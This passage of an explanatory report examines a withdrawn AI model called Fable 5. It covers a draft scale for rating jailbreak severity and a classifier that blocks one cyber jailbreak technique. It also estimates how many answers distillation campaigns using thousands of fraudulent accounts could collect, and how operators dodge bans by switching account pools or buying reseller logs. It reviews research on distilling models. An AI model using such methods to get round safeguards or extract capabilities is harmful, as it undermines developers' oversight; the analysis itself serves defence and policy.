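Moussouris had also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. She was partly right. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the 99% figure applies to one technique, and defenders now get more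 false alarms during ordinary debugging.

### How severe is a jailbreak without its model?

The two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
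- *Breadth* is how many different attacks or targets it works for.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

In the draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, assessors score each criterion and add up the scores. The total gives a severity level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 regardless of the other criteria. Assessors can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

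A jailbreak's severity is judged by comparison with other tools, so it can fall even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The draft has no special rule for a model that its developer has withdrawn, but the criteria still work. Applied to the technique in the Amazon report, they give roughly this:

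| Criterion | Fable 5 public (9–12 June) | Fable 5 off (12 June–1 July) | Fable 5 restored (from 1 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Little or none on Anthropic's tests; high if the officials are right | None | Little or none while the new classifier holds |
| Breadth | Several flaws, but one kind of task | No effect on the level | Unchanged |
| Ease of weaponisation | Simple request, then several manual steps | No effect on the level | Much harder, since the classifier blocks nearly every attempt |
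| Discoverability | Low at first, as the report was private | High, after public descriptions | High |

While Fable 5 was off, the jailbreak rated 0, even if the officials were right about how serious it had been. It could not get anything out of a model that wasn't running, and on Anthropic's evidence, people could already get the same answers from other models without it. But a saved jailbreak works again once the developer restores the model, unless something else has changed.

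On 11 June the technique was in a private report, but within days Moussouris and the press had described it publicly. If Anthropic had brought Fable 5 back with its old safeguards, far more people would have known how to get around them than before the withdrawal. The new classifier therefore did more lasting good than the nearly three weeks offline, although that period gave Anthropic time to build it.

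Anthropic now has a reporting programme that should keep later jailbreaks private for longer. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports, which gives researchers less reason to use it, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks in other fields such as biology.

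The draft also allows assessors to raise the level because of a single output, such as a new, critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Only patching the software would then help, as with any saved list of flaws.

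## How many answers can be collected in three days

One user might have saved a few hundred answers from Fable 5. A company that wants to train a rival model needs many more, so it uses software to send requests through many accounts at once. Anthropic has published counts for several such campaigns against earlier Claude models. These counts give a rough idea of how many answers a well-prepared company could have collected between 9 and 12 June.

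### The campaigns that Anthropic has reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI firms of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. The campaigns focused on programming, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which produces scores for reinforcement learning. According to Lawfare, Google had cited an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, which is smaller than any of these three campaigns.

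Anthropic made a bigger accusation in a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters). None of those exchanges was with Fable 5, which came out four days after that period ended.

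By September the count had grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with nearly 3 million on the busiest day. This period overlaps with the one in the letter, so adding the two totals would count some exchanges twice. If Anthropic used the same method both times, at least 122 million of the exchanges came after 5 June, or more than 2 million a day. Either Alibaba's traffic rose steeply that summer or Anthropic had since traced more of the earlier traffic to it. The operators apparently didn't stop for good on 5 June, and they may have been sending requests to Claude during Fable 5's three days. Anthropic says they were targeting Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

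### The replies, and how far to trust the numbers

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. It did not immediately respond in September either, according to the Reuters report in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's February post includes no replies from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

Others have answered on the companies' behalf. After the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry said in September that the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, former head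 of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method. It objects to fake accounts and to companies training on Claude's answers without permission, and it has since accused SenseTime of buying saved Claude conversations.

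None of these replies includes a different count, and only Anthropic has the server records needed to make one. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same operators, and that it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. Outsiders can't check any of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter controls on selling them chips.

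Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, back the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies, including Alibaba and the three from February. But the report gives the total only as "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which is too vague to confirm Anthropic's figures. The counts are probably good enough to show whether three days could yield thousands of answers or millions, but not much more.

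### A switch within 24 hours

The most useful finding for a short release is that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic, which doesn't name the model, released it during MiniMax's campaign. Anthropic spotted the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

This is technically plausible. A program that already sends requests to Claude can often switch models by changing the model name in each request. The accounts, the questions and the system for storing answers can stay the same, so most of the work of a distillation campaign happens before the new model exists.

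This is only one case, though, and Anthropic doesn't say how the traffic was spread over those 24 hours or whether the share kept rising. MiniMax also didn't face the restrictions that came with Fable 5. A doubling in price would make an operator hesitate to move everything from Opus 4.8.

### Working out a three-day total

The number of exchanges a campaign could collect from a new model is roughly

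exchanges = *r* × *s* × (*T* − *d*) × *u*,

where *r* is the number of requests it sends per day, *s* is the share it moves to the new model, *T* is the length of the release window in days, *d* is the delay before it switches, and *u* is the fraction of requests that the new model actually answers.

The letter's 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days average 640,000 a day. If a campaign of that size had sent everything to Fable 5 from the first hour, and Fable 5 had answered every request, the campaign would have collected 640,000 × 3 = 1.92 million exchanges. If it had instead moved half its traffic after a day, as MiniMax did, it would have collected 640,000 × ½ × 2 = 640,000 over the remaining two days.

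Anthropic hasn't published the average length of the answers in these campaigns. If we assume 4,000 tokens, each answer would cost 20 cents at Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens. The output would cost about $384,000 in the first case and $128,000 in the second.

The other campaigns in Anthropic's September report ran at very different rates. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, is a Chinese AI developer, and Xiaomi is an electronics company that also trains models.

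| Accused company | Exchanges counted | Period (2026) | Average per day | Three days at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (June letter) | 28.8 million | 22 April–5 June | 640,000 | 1.92 million |
| Alibaba (September report) | 151 million | May–July | 1.64 million | 4.9 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 864,000 | 2.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May–July | 250,000 | 750,000 |
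| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | 60,000 |

If each campaign started a day late and ran at half its average traffic, it would collect one average day's worth of answers over the three days, so the "average per day" column also gives the more cautious estimate.

The next table starts from that cautious estimate for the campaign in the letter. It changes one assumption at a time, except in the second row, which drops both the delay and the split in traffic.

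| Assumption | Exchanges | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One day's delay, half the traffic, 4,000 tokens per answer | 640,000 | $128,000 |
| No delay and all the traffic | 1.92 million | $384,000 |
| Two days' delay | 320,000 | $64,000 |
| Traffic as on Alibaba's busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Nearly $600,000 |
| Traffic at Xiaomi's average rate | 20,000 | $4,000 |
| 1,000 tokens per answer | 640,000 | $32,000 |
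| 20,000 tokens per answer | 640,000 | $640,000 |
| 30,000 tokens of input with each request | 640,000 | $320,000 |

The size of the existing operation affects the count most. Alibaba collected about 150 times as many exchanges on its busiest day as Xiaomi did on an average day. Delay has the next largest effect, especially in a short window. A one-day delay reduces the total by about 2% for a 45-day campaign, but by a third for a three-day one. The exact length of the window makes less difference. Over the 70 to 94 hours that Fable 5 was public, a campaign running at full rate would have collected between 1.87 and 2.51 million exchanges.

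The cost depends mostly on the length of the input and the answers. Input is cheaper per token than output, at $10 per million, but it can cost more in total during a long programming session, because the model may reread the code and the earlier steps at every turn.

Even so, money would hardly have stopped a large company. The $128,000 is about 2% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek publicly quoted for training its V3 model, a figure the US agencies consider misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Many operators would also pay less than the list price. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), unofficial resellers in China offer access to Claude at 70 to 90 percent below official prices. At those prices, the output in the cautious estimate would cost between $12,800 and $38,400. The free offer to subscribers would have made some of the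 answers cheaper still.

A count of exchanges can overstate how much training material was collected. In a programming task, a model may need dozens of exchanges to read files, run tests and correct its mistakes. At 50 exchanges per task, 640,000 exchanges yield only 12,800 completed tasks. Some exchanges produce no new material. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its own AI systems. How much a student model learns depends on more than the number of answers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists both the number of outputs and the computing power available for training as factors.

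### What would have lowered the total

Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive requests, spread over coordinated accounts and aimed at the abilities most useful for training. The US agencies also advise developers to watch for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage. Someone opening many accounts on 9 June to collect as much as possible from Fable 5 would have fit both descriptions. An older operation with established accounts would have stood out less on the agencies' measure.

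Detection takes time, however, and three days isn't long. The Frontier Model Forum points out that every common distillation method also has harmless uses. A company that asks Claude to grade thousands of answers may be testing its own product. MiniMax had made at least several million requests by the time Anthropic published its findings, and the campaign described in the Alibaba letter lasted more than six weeks. Anthropic hasn't said how soon it first noticed either campaign.

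Bans tend to interrupt collection rather than end it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. An interruption like this matters little over a few months, but losing half a day to a ban would remove a sixth of a three-day window, and an operator without a second pool would probably collect nothing more.

Blocking individual requests lowers *u*, the fraction of requests that the new model answers. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers for distillation when it launched Fable 5. If they had caught half of a campaign's requests, the cautious estimate would fall from 640,000 exchanges to 320,000. A collector using Anthropic's apps would also have had to filter out the answers that came from Opus 4.8.

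Capacity also limits how many answers can be collected. Developers restrict how much each account can use, and a popular new model may be slow or short of computing power. This limit was fairly loose for Alibaba, which on its busiest day sent nearly 3 million requests through a little over 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. Fable 5 probably took longer on each hard problem than the older models did, and Anthropic had less experience running it for the public, so the same accounts might have completed fewer requests.

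A collector also needs hundreds of thousands of varied, difficult tasks, which take work to write, because repeating one question 640,000 times is useless for training. Some of the accused companies already had a supply. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved conversations between its own models and their users, then ran them through Claude to get training material. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one of its models for this purpose, and most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some live customer requests on to Claude and kept at least some of the answers, so their customers in effect supplied the questions. Forwarding requests can be slower. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, an average of about 90,000 every three days.

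An operation that started on 9 June would have had to assemble its questions, accounts and software while the model was available, whereas one prepared in advance would have had them ready that morning. If the unprepared operation took two days to start collecting answers and then ran at Xiaomi's average rate, it would have collected 20,000 exchanges, compared with 640,000 for the prepared operation in the cautious estimate.

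Nobody outside the government and Anthropic had much reason to think on 9 June that Fable 5 would be gone by the weekend. A sensible collector would have started with a small batch, checked the quality and then scaled up. One Chinese lab had done this with an earlier Claude model, sending more than 12,000 test requests before its main campaign. Someone who worked that way in June might have been cut off while still testing. The estimates of 640,000 and 1.92 million are therefore better read as what a large operation could have collected than as what it was likely to collect.

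### Collection by resellers

Resellers of Claude access in China could have collected answers without planning a campaign. Their customers include students, programmers and hobbyists, and some resellers record the conversations and sell them to companies that train models. Uren calls these records "a happy by-product" of a service that people already pay for. Customers will want to try a new model when it comes out, and their requests are more varied than those a single company is likely to write.

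A rival developer could have done nothing during the three days and bought the records afterwards, because the withdrawal did not stop resellers from selling records they had already made. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such conversations, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect them. Uren thinks the export controls would probably have prevented distillation by Chinese companies, but only because they stopped everyone from using the model.

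There is no public estimate of how many Fable 5 conversations resellers recorded in June. Buyers would also have had trouble knowing what they were getting because, according to Uren, some resellers charge for a leading model but secretly send requests to a cheaper one.

### Whether anyone ran such a campaign against Fable 5

There is no public evidence of a campaign near this size against Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June. The Alibaba letter covers an earlier period, and the large campaigns in Anthropic's September report targeted its Opus models. Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving Fable. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic did not date the attempt.

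The US agencies accused Moonshot of extracting "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train its Kimi K3 model, but they did not say how many exchanges were involved or when they took place, so the collection could have happened after Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic has not reported a large campaign in June, which is some evidence that there wasn't one. It had found DeepSeek's first campaign, which was less than a quarter of the size of the cautious estimate, and it was presumably watching its new model closely. But a company that collected 20,000 answers over those three days, or bought them later from a reseller, could easily have escaped notice.

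## How much one model learns from another's answers

By the estimates above, a large operation could have saved about 640,000 answers from Fable 5, and a small one about 20,000. The number of answers alone doesn't determine how much a student model would have learned. In published experiments, 817 well-chosen answers more than tripled one model's score on a hard mathematics test, while about 100,000 ordinary ones did not improve another model's performance on factual questions. Much depends on the training method and on what the student could already do.

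### Three forms of distillation

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and then picks one. Distillation adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Suppose both models have read "The program crashes because the list is", and only three tokens can follow:

| Next token | Teacher's probability, *p* | Student's probability, *q* |
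|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| missing | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| long | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The simplest method is to train on the teacher's text. The teacher picks "empty", somebody saves the sentence, and training raises the probability that the student gives to "empty" in the same place. For a saved answer with the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training maximises

ln *q*(*y*₁) + ln *q*(*y*₂) + … + ln *q*(*y*ₙ),

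where *q*(*y*ₜ) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token number *t*, after reading the request and the teacher's earlier tokens. In the example, "empty" contributes ln 0.2 = −1.61 at first. If training lifts the student's probability to 0.4, it contributes −0.92. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. One saved sentence doesn't reveal that the teacher gave "missing" half the probability of "empty", so the student can only pick that up from many answers.

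Another method is to match the teacher's full probabilities. The word *distillation* comes from a 2015 paper about this method, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which describes training on a rival's text as closer to using synthetic data. Here training minimises the *divergence* between the two sets of probabilities, summed over every possible token *v*:

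D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) ln [*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)].

In the example, this is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.498. It falls to zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student now learns about all three tokens from a single position.

A student that learns only from the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In use, it has to continue from whatever it has written so far, including a wrong step that the teacher would not have taken. In *on-policy distillation*, the student therefore does the writing and the teacher scores it. (A *policy*, in reinforcement learning, is a model's way of choosing what to do next.) Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version that Xiaomi used for its model MiMo-V2-Flash. The student writes a whole answer. The teacher processes this text without adding to it, and returns the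 probability it would have given to each token. Each token then gets the score

ln *p*(*y*ₜ) − ln *q*(*y*ₜ),

and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. If the student writes "long", the score is ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −1.61. For "empty" it is +1.10, and for "missing" it is 0. Over many answers, this minimises the divergence with *p* and *q* swapped:

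D(*q*‖*p*) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.585.

Most of that comes from "long", the token the student overuses. Because every token gets a score, the student learns faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a whole attempt usually gets one score. On software tasks, Ma and colleagues' student matched its teacher after about 30,000 attempts. Joint reinforcement learning on several subjects needed at least 150,000 to get close.

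### What stops when the teacher goes offline

A developer can train this year's student on saved answers and then next year's, which may get more out of them.

Saved probabilities would last just as well, but outsiders rarely have them, because companies tend not to provide them through the API. An outsider can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. With a hundred answers, the estimate for the teacher's 0.6 probability of "empty" would fall between about 0.5 and 0.7. But this works only for the first few tokens, because the answers soon diverge, and it costs a hundred times as much as a single answer.

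On-policy scoring needs a live teacher because the student writes the text during training, and writes differently after each round. Ma and colleagues ran each teacher as a separate service, which the training program called whenever the student finished an answer. If Fable 5 had been that teacher, the training would have stopped on 12 June. The training would also have needed an API that returns probabilities for text the customer supplies.

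A rival can more easily ask a hosted model to grade its student's attempts during reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with Claude. This also stops when the model is withdrawn, because the rival can't collect grades for attempts its student hasn't made yet. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that Chinese labs use a model like Fable this way, because he thinks it costs too much and the grading is too unreliable to help much. The cost depends on the number of attempts. Ma and colleagues used about 150,000 in their reinforcement learning on software. Grading that many with Fable 5 would cost $52,500, at 30,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per attempt. A large company could pay that for an experiment, but its main training runs would presumably use far more attempts.

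A student model can learn from very few questions if the teacher is available throughout training. In *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), students trained on eight selected hard questions came close to the results of training on the full dataset, across four teacher-student pairs. But the teacher scored the students' attempts throughout, so the training required far more than eight exchanges.

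A developer that loses access to its teacher model can build partial substitutes from saved material, for example by training its own grader on saved grades. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes a method in which one model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, while the student learns to write answers that the first model can't distinguish from the teacher's. This training could presumably continue after the teacher is withdrawn if the developer has saved enough answers. In *self-distillation*, which *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists among the main directions of current research, a model acts as its own teacher. One copy is given a correct solution and scores what the other copy wrote without it.

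A saved Fable 5 answer could serve as that solution, though perhaps not for every student. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared the training signals from different teachers. For a 0.6-billion-parameter student, self-distillation with correct solutions gave the best signal. Solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model worked well for that student, but poorly for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and on hard mathematics.

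Ma and colleagues measured how much a student loses by having only saved text. They started with a Qwen model of 30 billion parameters, trained specialist teachers from it by reinforcement learning, and then taught the original model in different ways. For each method they calculated

share of the gap closed = (*s* − *s*₀) / (*s*ₜ − *s*₀),

where *s* is the student's score after training, *s*₀ its score before and *s*ₜ the specialist teacher's score. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems. The student began at 35.8% on it, and the teacher scored 51.2%. Training on the teacher's saved text took the student to 45.8%, or 65% of the way. Live scoring took it to 50.4%, or 95%. On following instructions, saved text alone closed the whole gap. Averaged over software, mathematics and instructions, saved text closed 82% and live scoring 94%.

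Training on saved text produced most of the improvement, and the remaining difference may be smaller than it looks. The software scores come from one attempt per problem, so the 4.6-point difference, or 23 problems, could be partly luck. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) also cites a study in which well-tuned training on fixed data matched this kind of on-policy distillation. But these teachers were closely related to their student, which would not be true of Fable 5.

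### The early attempts

In March 2023, Stanford's Alpaca chatbot, built from 52,000 examples, suggested that imitating a stronger model was easy. Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this more rigorously in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

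The imitators did no better than before on standard tests of knowledge and programming, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. One imitator, for example, answered a technical question with a neat list of differences that was entirely wrong.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write roughly 6,000 questions and answers on facts from Wikipedia. A model trained on these approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. They concluded that imitating ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and far more varied dataset, and that developers would gain more by building better base models. Developers did build better ones, and two years later small sets of answers had much larger effects.

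### A thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and got a reasoning trace and an answer to each from a Gemini model. They dropped badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 of the rest across 50 subjects, favouring long reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, on this set took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips.

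Training raised the student's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, from 26.7% to 50.0%. Forcing it to reason for longer raised this to 56.7%, close to the teacher's 60.0%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 49.0% to 56.6% with training. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 training answers correct, so the student seems to have learned a way of working more than the answers.

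When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 examples instead, the AIME score was 53.3%. A random thousand gave 36.7%. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the full set's 3.3-point advantage over the chosen thousand is a single problem. They used the lengths of the Gemini traces to choose, so they had to collect all 59,000 first. Somebody with three days of access would also have to collect the full set, but could choose from it after the model was withdrawn.

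Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used only 817 examples, selected from an initial pool of tens of millions of problems. The solutions came from human experts and several AI models. Training on them raised the same Qwen2.5 student's score on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 57.1%. (Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem and Muennighoff and colleagues took one, which may explain why the starting scores differ.) Training on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions instead lowered the student's average over ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3%. In a comparison using the same 500 problems, the best-explained and most carefully checked solutions led to AIME scores about 15 points higher than the sketchiest ones did.

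### Hundreds of thousands

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training six existing models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples. Muennighoff and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while their own student, trained on only a thousand examples, scored 50.0% without extra reasoning time. A good student can therefore learn a lot from a thousand examples, but less than from 800,000.

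*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on which choices matter when building a training set. Most used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 31,600 examples and changed one thing at a time. Scores on mathematics and programming rose steadily as the set grew from 316 examples to 31,600. Training on the final set of 1.2 million examples raised the model's average over 12 tests from 24.0% to 55.3%, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

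Two of their findings would help a collector with little time. Asking the teacher each question 16 times worked about as well as asking 16 times as many questions, so 40,000 good questions could produce 640,000 useful answers. Throwing out answers that looked wrong didn't help significantly, so the collector could skip that step.

A study at Apple shows what a few days of output could not do. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students from scratch by matching full probabilities, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. They started from a known formula for a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

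*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ)ᵞ,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. *E* is a floor that no amount of size or data can lower. Busbridge and colleagues' own formula predicts a student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size makes no difference beyond its effect on that loss.

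Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training if a teacher already exists and the student's training budget is below a threshold, which is higher for larger students. With enough data, ordinary training does just as well. The cautious estimate of 640,000 answers at 4,000 tokens each comes to 2.56 billion tokens, which is one two-hundredth the size of their largest datasets and doesn't include the teacher's token probabilities. Nobody could build a capable model from that alone, but a developer could use it to improve a model it already had.

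### Larger gains in 2026, and harder tasks

More careful selection of examples has since reduced the amount of data a student model needs to learn mathematics. In *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.1% on AIME 2025 after training on 10,000 examples and 35.1% after 50,000. DeepSeek's distilled model had scored 22.0% after 600,000 reasoning examples. The teachers produced far more text than the student trained on, because they wrote several candidate solutions to each question and only the best went into the training set.

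The most relevant results for Fable 5 concern *agents*, models that work through a task in many steps with tools. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 traces of another model doing such tasks. Its score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These gains are large, but the trained model is still well short of the best models. Fable 5, with some help from Opus 4.8, scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

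A three-day collection would probably hold fewer traces than that. The 12,800 completed tasks estimated earlier are close to the 10,000 that Raoof and colleagues used in their smaller experiments. In one of these, an 8-billion-parameter student model improved from 5.3% to 24.3% on 100 SWE-bench Verified problems, and from 1.5% to 7.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The student's performance depended heavily on the choice of tasks. Raoof and colleagues tried 95 sources of tasks, with 10,000 traces from each. The best source for software produced a student that solved 32.3% of the SWE-bench problems, while the source that came last overall produced one that solved none. Repetition helped less than it had in mathematics. Going from 31,600 traces to 100,000 by having the teacher redo the same tasks brought no clear improvement. Scores rose again when the researchers had a model rewrite 997 of the task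 descriptions into more than 21,000 versions, even though the problems stayed the same. Rewriting tasks takes little work, but it has to be done before the teacher goes offline.

| Study | Student | Examples | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 817 | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 1,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
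| *DeepSeek-R1* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 800,000 | AIME 2024 | – | 72.6% |
| Guha and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.2 million | AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 53.3% |
| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion | 100,000 traces | SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| Raoof and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion | 100,000 traces | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5% | 26.2% |

### Why small sets work, and when they fail

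Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their student could already reason, because the trillions of tokens in its original training included a great deal of reasoning, and that the thousand examples only "activated" this ability. Ye and colleagues tested a similar idea by training Qwen2.5 and an older model, Qwen1.5, on the same 817 examples. The two models have the same number of parameters, but Qwen1.5 saw less mathematics and code in its original training. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, against 57.1% for Qwen2.5, a difference that must have come from the models rather than the examples.

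A student model can learn from a small set of another model's answers how to set out a proof, check a step or start again after an error, because these habits apply to thousands of problems. The set can't supply facts that the student has never learned, since knowing one date doesn't help with another. This fits the results of Gudibande and colleagues, who found that broad imitation left factual knowledge unchanged, while 6,000 examples on a narrow subject improved it.

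Long agent tasks are harder to learn from a small set of examples. The files, tools and error messages differ from task to task, and an early mistake can spoil the rest of the task. That may be why saved text worked less well for software than for mathematics or following instructions in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

Weak students also gain less. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on traces from commercial models. Its score on school-level word problems rose from 0.76% to 53.57% with traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and about as much with traces from GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. The low starting score suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form before training, so some of the gain may come from learning the format. On harder competition problems, it scored only 16.33% after training on Claude's traces, compared with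 11.25% after training on questions and answers without reasoning. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites findings that small students learn better from short solutions and get much worse after training on even a little long reasoning.

All the large gains in mathematics came from sets that included the teacher's reasoning, which a developer can withhold.

### The strongest teacher is often not the best

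Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers on the same tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest on the tests but produced the weakest student, which averaged 11.9%. The student of GLM 4.7, an older and less capable model from Zhipu, averaged 18.2%. A year earlier, Guha and colleagues had likewise found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 beat it by 23 points on one science test and by 8 or 9 on two others.

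One reason is that a strong model may leave out steps that a weaker one needs. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two versions of a teacher with nearly the same accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. The wordier teacher's student reached 58.96%, while the briefer teacher's student reached 56.88%. Raoof and colleagues likewise got better students by keeping only traces with at least five turns.

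The teacher's behavior may also differ too much from the student's. Busbridge and colleagues found that as the teacher gets better, the student's loss improves up to a point and then worsens. They call this the *capacity gap* and attribute it to a difference in how much the two models can learn, which depends only partly on size.

In an extreme case with live scoring, Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics teacher with a much larger and stronger Qwen model, which initially diverged from the student about five times as much. The student then scored 51.6% on AIME 2026, compared with 54.5% before any distillation and 65.3% with the original teacher. When the large teacher scored its 64 most likely tokens at each position, instead of only the one the student had written, training collapsed and the student got less than 1% right.

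Nobody has published a controlled comparison that includes Fable 5 as a teacher. It could be an excellent teacher for a large student model and a poor one for a small model, and you couldn't tell this from its benchmark scores.

### How much distillation contributes

US AI labs describe distillation as a main way for rivals to catch up. Anthropic argued in February that Chinese labs can improve quickly this way, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safeguards.

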